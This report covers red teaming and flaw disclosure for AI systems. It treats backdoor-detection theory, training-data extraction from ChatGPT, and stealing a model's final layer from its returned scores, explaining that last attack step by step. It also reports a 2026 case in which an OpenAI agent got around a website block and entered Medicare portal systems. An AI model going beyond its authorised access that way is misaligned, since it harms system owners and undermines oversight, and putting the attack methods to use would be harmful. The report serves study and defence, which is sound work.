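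The defender in this game examines a particular input, which is easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor at all. Even so, Christiano and colleagues proved that, for general programs of moderate size, a defender with limited computing time can do at most negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes one-way functions and a way to scramble programs that hides useful details of how they work. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, they found a fast defence when the inputs are uniformly random. The defender counts the questions used to reach the answer, since a trigger tends to need unusually many.

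Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the scrambled programs in their proof. They consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be hard to understand in a looser sense, and that this could hide deceptive behaviour. But a developer knows more than the defender in their game, because it has the training data and can observe all of training. In their proof, a defender with the secret key used to build the program could easily identify the trigger. They suggest studying games in which the defender learns how the function was made, to see whether this makes detection feasible.

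## How the meaning of red teaming changed

Proofs cover few of the systems that companies release, so developers mostly find weaknesses by having someone attack the system, which they usually call red teaming. Military planners and network defenders used the term first, for exercises with different adversaries, targets and definitions of success.

### War games and computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented its own troops and red pieces the enemy. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates "red team" as a formal US military term to the 1960s, when it meant the people who played the Soviet Union.

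In September 1964, for example, the Pentagon held a secret war game called Sigma II-64 to examine its options in Vietnam. Senior officials played on both sides. The CIA's deputy director sat on the red team, and a Defense Department official played the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh. The red team faced a strategy of gradually heavier bombing. It avoided a direct fight with US forces and worked to undermine the South Vietnamese government, and the outcome suggested that bombing would stiffen North Vietnam's will to resist. The red team succeeded by exposing a weak assumption rather than by breaking into anything. The national security adviser and other officials who shaped the war took part and saw the result, but President Johnson still approved a campaign of gradually heavier bombing, which began in 1965.

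The US military kept this broad meaning for decades. In *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, counted both playing the adversary and playing devil's advocate as red teaming.

Red teams reached computing in the 1980s through the National Security Agency, which protects the US government's classified systems. According to Majumdar and colleagues, independent evaluators played the attacker, looking for ways into those systems and identifying weaknesses for the owners to fix. Red teaming always differed somewhat from ordinary vulnerability testing, and the Defense Science Board's *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001) listed it separately from vulnerability assessments and vulnerability evaluations.

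Red teaming differs from penetration testing, which the defenders usually know about in advance. A red team imitates a particular kind of attacker with a particular goal. It may deceive staff or enter buildings, and nobody warns the defenders, who are known as the blue team.

Suppose a hospital hires both penetration testers and a red team. The testers spend two weeks on the server that holds patient records and report fourteen weaknesses. The red team plays a criminal gang that wants the records. It calls the help desk, persuades someone to reset a password, and copies a dummy file, using only one weakness. Its report describes how the gang would get in and whether anyone would notice. The hospital needs both reports, but the red team's contains little about the other thirteen weaknesses.

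Since a red team does things that would otherwise be crimes, it first agrees rules of engagement with the organisation that hired it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes these rules as setting the scope, the threat model, prohibited actions, the testers' legal protection and the timetable for disclosure. Afterwards the red team has to demonstrate what it found and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation has to work with the team on a remedy.

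### AI red teams and crowdworkers

Some AI red teams existed several years before the current chatbots, and the teams at large companies kept much of the term's cybersecurity meaning. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed accounts that Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA published in 2023. All three tested the underlying models as well as the applications that users type into. Google's list of attacks included stealing a model and planting a backdoor in one. NVIDIA's team looked at the whole process of developing a model and held tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined failure. Specialists still played a malicious outsider and reported their findings to the company.

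With chatbots, red teaming came to mean provoking unwanted outputs, which didn't require gaining access to a system. Users can provoke hateful or false answers on purpose or by accident, and developers want to see those answers first. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who deliberately tempt a model into saying things it shouldn't and record how it happened. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for this work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

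Some work described as red teaming had no adversary. Feffer and colleagues found that some early efforts, including Microsoft's for Bing Chat, were mostly open-ended experiments to learn what the underlying model could do, which researchers call capability elicitation. A security team that discovers a model can write working malware has learned something important, but it has not shown that any defence failed.

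In 2022 researchers at Anthropic had several hundred crowdworkers without special training act as adversaries. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the workers were told to "make the AI behave badly" and then judged whether the answers were harmful. The researchers published all 38,961 attacks so that others could test their own models. A cyber red team would rarely publish its attacks, because readers could learn from its report how to break into a particular organisation.

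Crowdworkers are cheap and numerous, but how they work affects what they find. Feffer and colleagues report that crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and that some kept returning to subjects that easily produced harmful answers. A high count of successful attacks can therefore come from a few easy subjects while a difficult and more dangerous one goes untested.

### Models that attack models

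Also in 2022, DeepMind researchers replaced the human attacker with a language model that wrote questions for DeepMind's Gopher model. A classifier then picked out the offensive answers. A program can ask far more questions than a crowdworker and is limited mainly by computing power.

The classifier determines what counts as success in this arrangement. Developers train such classifiers on existing collections of offensive conversation, so the search will miss any kind of harm missing from those collections. A person who finds an unfamiliar problem, such as a chatbot politely encouraging a user's delusions, can at least report it.

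Automation soon became common in research. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on red teaming and jailbreaks by method. In 42 of them, AI models helped to write the attacks or check the results, and in 20, people did everything by hand. Another 14 used a search that keeps altering a prompt until an attack works, much like the adaptive attacks described earlier, and 28 targeted a specific weakness, such as a language in which the model had little training. The assumed adversary also varied, and could only type prompts in some papers but could corrupt the training data in others.

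### The DEF CON events

DEF CON is a large annual hacker conference in the United States. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition there in which the public attacked eight language models from several companies. Over 2,000 volunteers took part, including security consultants, doctoral students, people who could not program and some children. The organisers set goals such as making a model confidently give a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or reveal a fake credit card number.

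CSET thought the event was good public education but had little to do with hacking. It compared the exercise to stress testing, in which engineers push a product past its normal limits. Some organisers acknowledged that their use of the term "red teaming" was ambiguous. Focusing on prompts also excludes AI systems that do not take language as input.

The 2024 event was less ambitious than the previous year's but used a stricter method. CSET (2024) describes participants attacking one model with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. The organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Participants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce the bad output. A bigoted answer seen once in 500 tries might have won a point the year before,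 but would have made a weak report in 2024. Judges assessed each report by hand through the weekend.

This version was closer to security work because it had a written standard, evidence that others could reproduce, and someone to receive the report. The target was still a single model, attacked by typing. At the conference, CSET's staff found that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for adversarial testing through prompts, while cybersecurity people still used "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks.

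### Six cases and an executive order

Feffer and colleagues wanted to know what organisations did when they claimed to have red-teamed a model. They searched reports and news stories and found six exercises with enough public detail to compare:

| Model tested | Organisation | Who attacked | Rounds of testing | Examples public at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | Repeated | No |
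| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Experts | Repeated | Some |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Language models | One | Some |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | One | All 38,961 attacks |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | National security experts | One | No |
| Several | DEF CON | Volunteers | One | No |

The organisations had different purposes and threat models. A few looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security, while more looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. None published the full cost, so it is hard for an outside group to judge whether it could afford a similar exercise. Companies had reason to withhold examples, since some answers could help an attacker, but readers often could not tell whether the developer had fixed the problems testers found.

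All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. This is weaker evidence against the exercises than it sounds. The developers may have fixed the worst problems before release, and an exercise that stopped a release might never have become public, so it would be missing from the sample. Feffer and colleagues also give a structural reason, which is that employees have an interest in the product's release, and outside testers, who might recommend stopping it, usually have no power to do so. Feffer and colleagues credit red teaming with revealing, in every case, harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

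Feffer and colleagues sorted the risks in 104 research papers into those that everyone would call harmful, such as leaking private data, and those on which people disagree, such as hate speech or telling someone how to build a bomb. Of these papers, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the agreed kind. Feffer and colleagues think this is the wrong emphasis. As a side effect, some models trained to avoid disputed answers also refuse harmless questions, in one case about where to buy a can of coke. Their sorting is debatable, however, since people who disagree about whether a text is offensive may still agree that detailed weapons instructions are dangerous.

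The US government adopted the term while its meaning was still unsettled. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red teaming eight times and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations or the potential for misuse. The order also required developers of models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to share the results of all their red-team safety tests with the federal government.

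Feffer and colleagues objected that the definition did not establish who should take part besides the developer, what resources they should have, which risks they should look for, how to document the results or whether red teaming was enough by itself. Both six months of work by specialists and an afternoon of informal testing by colleagues could have met it. Donald Trump rescinded the order after he returned to office, so nobody learned how regulators would have applied it.

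### Security theatre, cybersecurity or social criticism

Feffer and colleagues argue that companies and officials come close to security theatre when they present red teaming, as publicly defined, as the answer to every risk of generative AI. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The researchers accept red teaming as a broad label for many useful activities and think companies may be doing it well in private. They propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, including what the threat model is, which specific weakness is being sought, what level of risk is acceptable and who is responsible for fixing any problems found.

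CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies, attributes the problem partly to how people interpret the results. When a company promises to red-team a model for safety, the public tends to assume the model will be safe afterwards. But the exercise only measures safety at one point in time, and the result may change with the next version of the model or another set of testers. Cyber red teaming has the same limitation. The practice becomes theatre when someone presents the result as a guarantee, not simply because the evidence is weak.

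Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming and should adopt its rules. Three of them, including Sinha and Feffer, had also worked on the study of the six cases, and the newer paper offers a remedy for the vagueness that study found. It compares 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported the preparatory agreement with the host, the scan for openings or the attack on ordinary software that make up much of a cyber exercise.

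An attacker who wants to read a user's email might try a prompt injection against the user's AI assistant or steal the user's password. A team that attacks only the model will miss the password theft, and a conventional security team may not know how to attempt the prompt injection. Sinha and colleagues therefore want joint teams that imitate a specified attacker. Under their proposed rules, the organization hosting the test would define the scope and give legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The testers would stay within the scope and report what they find under an agreed disclosure policy.

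They acknowledge that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, whereas programmers can often repair a flaw in conventional software with a small change to the code. Security engineers have faced a similar problem with Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that has no general repair. Manufacturers have dealt with it by blocking particular attacks and making others harder to carry out. A red team that gets past a model's refusals would similarly recommend further layers of protection around the model.

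Opponents of this position think AI systems are different in kind. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounty programmes, and they worry that cybersecurity's categories would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teaming grew to cover the internet, then cloud computing, then connected household devices, and that expanding its institutions would be cheaper than building new ones.

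Their case is strong for agents and other products that connect a model to ordinary software. Their count of papers is weaker evidence about practice, since the accounts from Google and NVIDIA show that some company teams were already testing much more than prompts in 2023. Rules of engagement also suit some of the harms that AI developers test for poorly. If a chatbot slowly makes a lonely user more dependent on it, there may be no attacker to imitate and no moment when a defence fails. Sinha and colleagues suggest bringing in psychologists for such cases, which is sensible but moves the work somewhat away from cybersecurity.

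Majumdar and colleagues go further, arguing that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan and that testing a finished model misses its purpose. They propose a red team that follows an AI system through seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and includes lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists as well as engineers. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and who might suffer if the project succeeds. Later, it would examine the data, the interface and the incentives of the people running the system. They describe the exercise as collaborative and do not want red teamers to collect clever tricks that break the product.

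This is close to what the officers in the 1964 war game did when they attacked an assumption. But a team that may question anything has no clear point at which it has succeeded or finished, and a company could call almost any meeting about risk a red-team exercise. That would worsen the vagueness Feffer and colleagues complained about. Majumdar and colleagues still include narrower tests of the model itself, and they want a separate blue team, tracking of every issue, and checks that the fixes work.

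Gillespie and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, extend the argument to the red team's own members. The background of whoever decides which outputs count as harmful affects the decision. They compare this with social media companies, which at first had their own employees judge harmful posts and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities received. They also warn that the work can harm testers, who spend their days provoking and reading disturbing material. They present these points as observations and a call for research, not as findings.

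### What practitioners describe

Interviews give a messier picture of red teaming than these proposals do. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI at companies, universities and government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers recruited them through social media and personal referrals, and Chinese content rules affected some of the work, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

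The interviewees disagreed about what the job was. People at firms that sell red teaming described imitating hackers to find flaws in systems and networks. One technology company employee said he was testing how systems and users reacted. A risk expert compared the work to content moderation done in advance. In one government project, instead of imitating an adversary, testers wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a regulator's list.

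Red and blue roles often merged too. One interviewee studied new threats, attacked the system, analysed the result and suggested improvements himself. This is efficient, but another interviewee pointed out that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults in predictable places. Only a few interviewees used automated attack tools. 11 of 15 had high hopes for such tools but did not rely on existing ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

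Managers also limited what red teams could achieve. Eleven interviewees described testing that started only after developers had built the software, and four of them said it started just before release, when a serious finding meant an expensive delay. One team attacking a weather forecasting system got into its internal controls and paused the sensors. The defending blue team could not fix the flaw, and the company's furious leaders ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the interviewee said. An engineer at another company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst.

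These accounts support Majumdar and colleagues' point about timing, since a team that arrives in the last week cannot change the design. They also show a limit to the cybersecurity remedy. The weather team had a realistic attacker, a real target and a demonstrated break-in, as a cyber red team should, but its managers still rejected the result. Written rules of engagement might have protected the testers, but only if the company had been willing to follow them.

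### Definitions and decisions in 2026

Standards bodies are still working on a common definition. In April 2025 the international organisations ISO and IEC began a specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, that is meant to cover the terminology of AI red teaming, how to choose objectives and attack methods, and how to plan an exercise. It was still at the project stage in August 2026. Its scope links the methods to an existing series of software testing standards. A companion draft, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, lists red teaming among the methods for assessing the quality of systems that generate text, and counts safety as part of quality.

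Both drafts treat red teaming as a form of testing. This is narrower than the social inquiry Majumdar and colleagues want, but broader than imitating an attacker. NIST's 2025 glossary had already moved in this direction. Participants in CSET's workshop generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods, though some red teamers there thought it does not always need them.

An agreed definition of red teaming would not settle what happens after a red team reports its findings. The executive order would have required companies to share their results but not to act on them. Company frameworks could fill this gap by specifying which results would block a release, but many of them lack measurable conditions.

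The clearest recent effects of red teaming are on design. For example, Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers between bounty trials. Red-team results are easiest to act on in such narrow cases, where the developer has decided beforehand what counts as a failure and is willing to commit the resources to fix it.

In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. The question did not cover whether those teams should be able to stop a deployment.

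## Reporting flaws in AI systems: the transfer of disclosure norms

A red team reports what it finds to the organisation that hired it. Outsiders also find flaws, often in systems whose owners never asked them to look, and security researchers have argued for decades about what these outsiders should do with their findings. The usual answer today is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells the party that can fix the flaw and tells the public after an agreed period. Researchers who attack language models have borrowed the practice, but it suits some AI flaws much better than others.

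### How coordinated disclosure works in software

Many software companies used to ask researchers to report flaws privately and not publish them. They reasoned that publishing a flaw helps attackers until users have installed a fix. Critics answered that attackers often find the same flaw on their own, and that a company has little reason to hurry while its customers don't know about it. From 1993, some researchers posted complete technical details on Bugtraq, an open mailing list, and called this full disclosure. It pressured companies to fix flaws, but it also gave attackers the details.

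Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, and its supporters still disagree about who should set the timetable. Google has a team, Project Zero, that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Before the team existed, its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), this worked badly for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never repaired some of the flaws at all. The team now sets the date itself:

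1. It sends the vendor a private technical report, which includes a warning that the details will become public in 90 days.
2. The vendor develops a fix, often with the team's help.
3. If users can get the fix within 90 days, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out, which gives users time to install it.
4. If there is no fix by day 90, the team publishes anyway. A vendor that commits to releasing a fix within another 14 days can get an extension, but the details still come out by day 120.

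The team publishes a flaw 30 days after the vendor fixes it, so a flaw fixed on day 40 becomes public on day 70. If attackers are already using a flaw, the team gives the vendor seven days instead of 90. If a vendor declines to fix something, the team stops treating it as a security flaw and publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's answer.

By July 2025 the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws before a fix was available. Since it began to offer extensions in 2015, vendors have fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days and another 12% during the extension. These are Google's figures about its own policy, and they do not show how quickly vendors would have fixed flaws without a deadline. The team does report that one vendor's response time for the same product improved by 40% over seven years, though the team chose which vendors to mention.

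Google Project Zero also defends publishing unfixed flaws. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to break into a modern system, and the team's report typically describes one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found another way in. The team adds that it publishes very few unfixed flaws, so the pressure its deadline puts on every vendor is worth the small risk from each.

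### Training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely if the prompt repeated a word. On 31 July he and his colleagues found long passages of its output in a public collection of text used to train language models, and realised that ChatGPT was reproducing text it had memorised.

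Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reported recovering more than ten thousand memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in queries. Some of the output contained personal details, such as a real email address and phone number. ChatGPT had appeared about 50 times more private than any other model under earlier attacks, but the new attack caused it to output training data about 150 times as often as it did when behaving normally.

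The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, allowed the standard 90 days and published on 28 November. They also sent drafts to the developers of the open models they studied, including Mistral and LLaMA. Of the commercial models they tested, the attack worked only on ChatGPT. The odd behaviour was not entirely secret, since several other people had found it by early August, but they had not realised that the text was training data.

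CPO Magazine later reported that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem but had made no public statement. Journalists who tried the attack got different output or ordinary answers. The researchers' blog post, *Extracting training data from ChatGPT*, explained why such a patch could not fully solve the problem. It distinguished the exploit, a particular prompt, from the vulnerability, which is that the model memorises its training data and can stop behaving like a chatbot. A filter that blocks requests to repeat a word stops the exploit, but a quite different prompt may still extract the same data.

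The same distinction exists in software, where a firewall can block one malicious command aimed at a database while the faulty program behind it remains open to others. But a programmer who finds that fault generally knows how to rewrite the code, whereas OpenAI could not have removed the memorisation by correcting a line of code. The researchers published partly to warn people not to use language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards, and that warning was useful whether or not OpenAI had blocked the prompt.

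### The partial theft of a production model

A few months later, several of the same researchers reported a flaw with a much clearer remedy. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that customers of some commercial services could work out part of a model's secret weights from its answers.

The attack relies on the last step of a language model, which multiplies an internal state of h numbers by a matrix W to get a score for each of the l tokens the model could produce next. In a large model, l may be about 100,000 and h only a few thousand. The h numbers determine all l scores, so the scores are not independent.

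Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and an internal state of two numbers. Each set of three scores is a point in space, and all the points lie on one plane because the internal state has only two numbers. Someone who collects enough points will see the plane and conclude that h, the size of the internal state, is 2. The researchers did the same in thousands of dimensions. On an open model whose true h was 2,048, the number of independent directions in the scores grew with each query until it reached 2,048. The same calculation recovers W, the matrix that converts the internal state into scores, apart from an unknown h × h transformation.

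Commercial services did not show customers the full list of scores, but Google and OpenAI let them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the most likely ones. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the scores. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that recovering the same layer from one version of GPT-3.5 would cost up to about $2,000. That layer is a small part of a model, and the researchers saw no immediate practical harm from its theft and no obvious way to reach the layers behind it.

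"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) presents an attack that the researchers thought of in 2020. They realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that were not, in case a variant worked there. OpenAI gave them permission before they attacked its models and confirmed their results. The researchers then deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, left the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models out of the paper.

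According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, Google began restricting queries that combined the two features after the 90 days, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. The attack became considerably more expensive but remained possible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so the attack had never worked on its models.

Carlini and colleagues argued, as Project Zero does about software, that the flaw existed whether or not they reported it and that malicious people would probably find it too. Another research group had found it at about the same time.

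The procedure worked well here, but the circumstances were favourable. The flaw was well defined, both sides could verify it, and a change to the service made it much harder to exploit. The researchers also had unusual access, since nine of the fourteen worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. An unknown student with the same discovery might not have got permission in advance.

### Where the analogy fails

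A 90-day deadline assumes that the vendor can repair the flaw in roughly that time, which is often impossible for an AI model. Security engineers also face a few flaws they cannot fix. Sinha and colleagues note that the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure and too entrenched to replace. Google extended the deadline for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown to 216 days. It has made only ten such exceptions in about 2,100 cases, but for AI models the exceptions could easily outnumber the ordinary cases.

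Sinha and colleagues suggest longer deadlines for AI flaws and a different way of counting them. Security catalogues already list general types of weakness separately from their appearances in particular products. Under the same system, prompt injection would be a permanent entry, and each working attack would be a separate flaw that a company could fix and a researcher could then describe publicly. This would have suited the ChatGPT case. A longer deadline is less useful when no fix is coming, because it only delays the warning to people who might otherwise keep their data out of the system.

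Project Zero reports a flaw to the vendor responsible and normally refuses to tell other affected companies, because wider sharing had increased the risk of leaks and slowed down fixes. A jailbreak often works on models from several companies. In 2023, for example, Andy Zou, Carlini and their colleagues found that inputs developed against Vicuna also worked on commercial chatbots. Someone who finds such a jailbreak can tell all the companies and risk a leak, or tell only one and leave the rest exposed. Companies that have built products on those models may need to know as well. If a model's weights are public, its developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

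It is also hard to agree on what counts as a flaw. A vendor can usually check that a certain file crashes its program, but whether a chatbot flatters its users too much or gives a biased answer is partly a matter of opinion. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) covers research into any unwanted behaviour that a company's usage policy normally forbids. This test is workable, but it means the same answer can be a flaw in one company's model and acceptable in another's. The Project Zero rule for rejected reports would also have the odd effect of letting the finder of a jailbreak publish it if the company refused to accept it as a flaw.

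Some findings are dangerous to publish at all. Project Zero's defence of publication depends on attackers needing skill and further work to use what they read, but a jailbreak may be usable by anyone who can copy text. If a tester has also obtained detailed instructions for a weapon, those remain dangerous after the company fixes the model. According to Feffer and colleagues, Anthropic's 2023 red teaming with national security experts led the company to pilot a process for sharing such findings with the affected parties.

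Researchers can publish an attack's general method and success rate but keep the prompts private. Others then cannot easily reproduce the work or check whether a later defence stops the attack. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who share sensitive results only with close contacts because nobody has told them what is acceptable. Their evidence is informal discussion among themselves and colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

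### Safe harbours, flaw reports and bounties

Testing a commercial model requires an account, which the company can close. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Because suspended researchers also lose the means to do other work, fear of suspension can push people toward harmless topics. Companies run access programmes for selected researchers, but Longpre's group believed that applicants with personal connections had an advantage.

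"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposes that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts. Computer security offers a precedent for the legal commitment. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith researchers, but that policy covers only criminal charges, not company lawsuits or account suspensions.

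A malicious user can claim to be a researcher, so the group suggested that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts to protect, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Appeals protect researchers less, but they don't require the company to identify honest researchers in advance.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules for the people who look for them. It also called for companies to run disclosure programmes that accept reports of more than conventional security bugs and protect the people who submit them, and for shared infrastructure to pass a report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw. The last proposal addresses the problem of many vendors, though it would also risk the leaks that Project Zero complains of.

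Sinha and colleagues would have existing security institutions handle such reports, as well as red teaming. However, few security offices have staff to assess a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

Bounty programmes avoid some of the difficulties by defining the flaw in advance. In Anthropic's trials with HackerOne, participants knew which questions they had to get the model to answer, and they had permission to attack it. But the company chooses the questions and judges the entries, and an outsider who finds a serious problem of another kind gains nothing from the programme.

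By late 2026 coordinated disclosure was well established among researchers who attack commercial models, and companies had changed their products in response. Companies still had wide discretion over which reports to accept and what to publish. Governments had begun to focus more on a different kind of report, in which a company discloses that its own system has harmed others.

### Flaws that AI systems find in other people's software

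AI companies have also started to report flaws themselves, because their models can find them in software written by others. Google DeepMind and Project Zero do this jointly in an effort called Big Sleep. Writing for Project Zero in July, Willis (2025) announced a trial rule that applies to both. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Google publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date on which the 90 days end. The technical details stay private as before.

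The announcement helps companies that build the affected software into their own products, because they learn that a fix is coming and can prepare to pass it on. It also gives attackers a hint about where to look, but Google Project Zero considers the hint nearly worthless, since all complex software contains flaws.

Because the same rules apply to Big Sleep, vendors can handle a flaw the same way whether a person or a program found it. The number of reports may matter more to them. Project Zero's 2,131 reports took a team of specialists more than a decade, and 90 days proved long enough for most vendors. A program that searches continuously could send a small volunteer project more valid reports in a month than its members could fix in a year. The deadline would then make many unfixed flaws public, and the team's argument that publishing them does little harm holds only if there are few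 of them. AI companies could avoid this by limiting how many reports they send at once or by including tested fixes, which Project Zero already does in some cases.

### The Medicare portal

In 2026 OpenAI had to report an intrusion by its own agent. The company had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. When a website blocked access to some of the data, the agent got around the restriction and entered the systems behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It viewed unpublished statistics and the names of internal files. The Australian government believes the agent did not reach any personal information.

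The dates come from several news reports, among them TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026):

- 18 June: the agent enters the portal.
- 11 August: OpenAI discovers the intrusion while reviewing its models' activity, after the revelation that its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face.
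- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal.
- 15 September: Services Australia informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency.
- 6 October: Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney and calls the company's response "not good enough".

The government learned of the intrusion 84 days after it happened and 30 days after OpenAI found out. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Security researchers also check a flaw before reporting it. Nasr and his colleagues took 30 days between recognising ChatGPT's training data and sending OpenAI a draft, and nobody seems to have objected.

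OpenAI's situation was different because its agent had already broken in. Someone who finds a flaw without exploiting it can reasonably spend some weeks checking the report. The victim of an intrusion needs to know at once, because it has to close the opening, check what the intruder took and decide whether to inform the public. OpenAI sent its report to a public mailbox for vulnerability reports, which would have been correct for a flaw in the portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the mailbox an unacceptable way to report that OpenAI's agent had been inside a government system.

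Kwon accepted most of this at the hearing. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted more facts before it spoke to anyone, and had learned to inform people even with partial information. He also said, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), that in a later case OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another improper access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and text messages that reveal delays and worries in the federal government's own handling of the matter.

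On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of an urgent review, including a duty on AI companies to report cyber incidents and cases of models acting against their intended purpose. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that a new regulator would enforce the rules with heavy penalties, and that the government plans to put its AI bill to parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

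A duty to report covers only the incidents a company discovers. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the intrusion if OpenAI had not written to it. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for other cases, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic's Dave Orr told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. If the law counts the reporting deadline from when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company that searches less will have less to report. According to Infobae, the government's November statement gave no deadlines and did not define an out-of-control model.

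## The argument that alignment needs a security mindset

An organisation can adopt procedures such as threat models, red teams and disclosure deadlines one at a time. Some alignment researchers make the broader claim that anyone who wants to build a safe and very capable AI system has to think like a good security engineer, and that few people who build AI do. They and their critics have argued mainly in blog posts and on internet forums, so the debate has few experiments and many analogies, and some of its better arguments come from anonymous commenters.

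### Schneier's ants and other harmless failures

In a 2008 essay, *The Security Mindset*, Bruce Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box contained a card that buyers could fill in with their address so the company would mail them some. His friend was surprised that ants could come by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. When he heard about SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables as proof of ownership, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

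Schneier wrote that engineers usually think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail. He suspected that this habit was harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, but he was writing partly to praise a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students review the security of everyday things. One student reported that a car dealer had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name. Schneier didn't know whether the dealer's insurance would cover a theft, so he couldn't say whether the lax check was a mistake. He thought the important step was to notice the weakness and question it.

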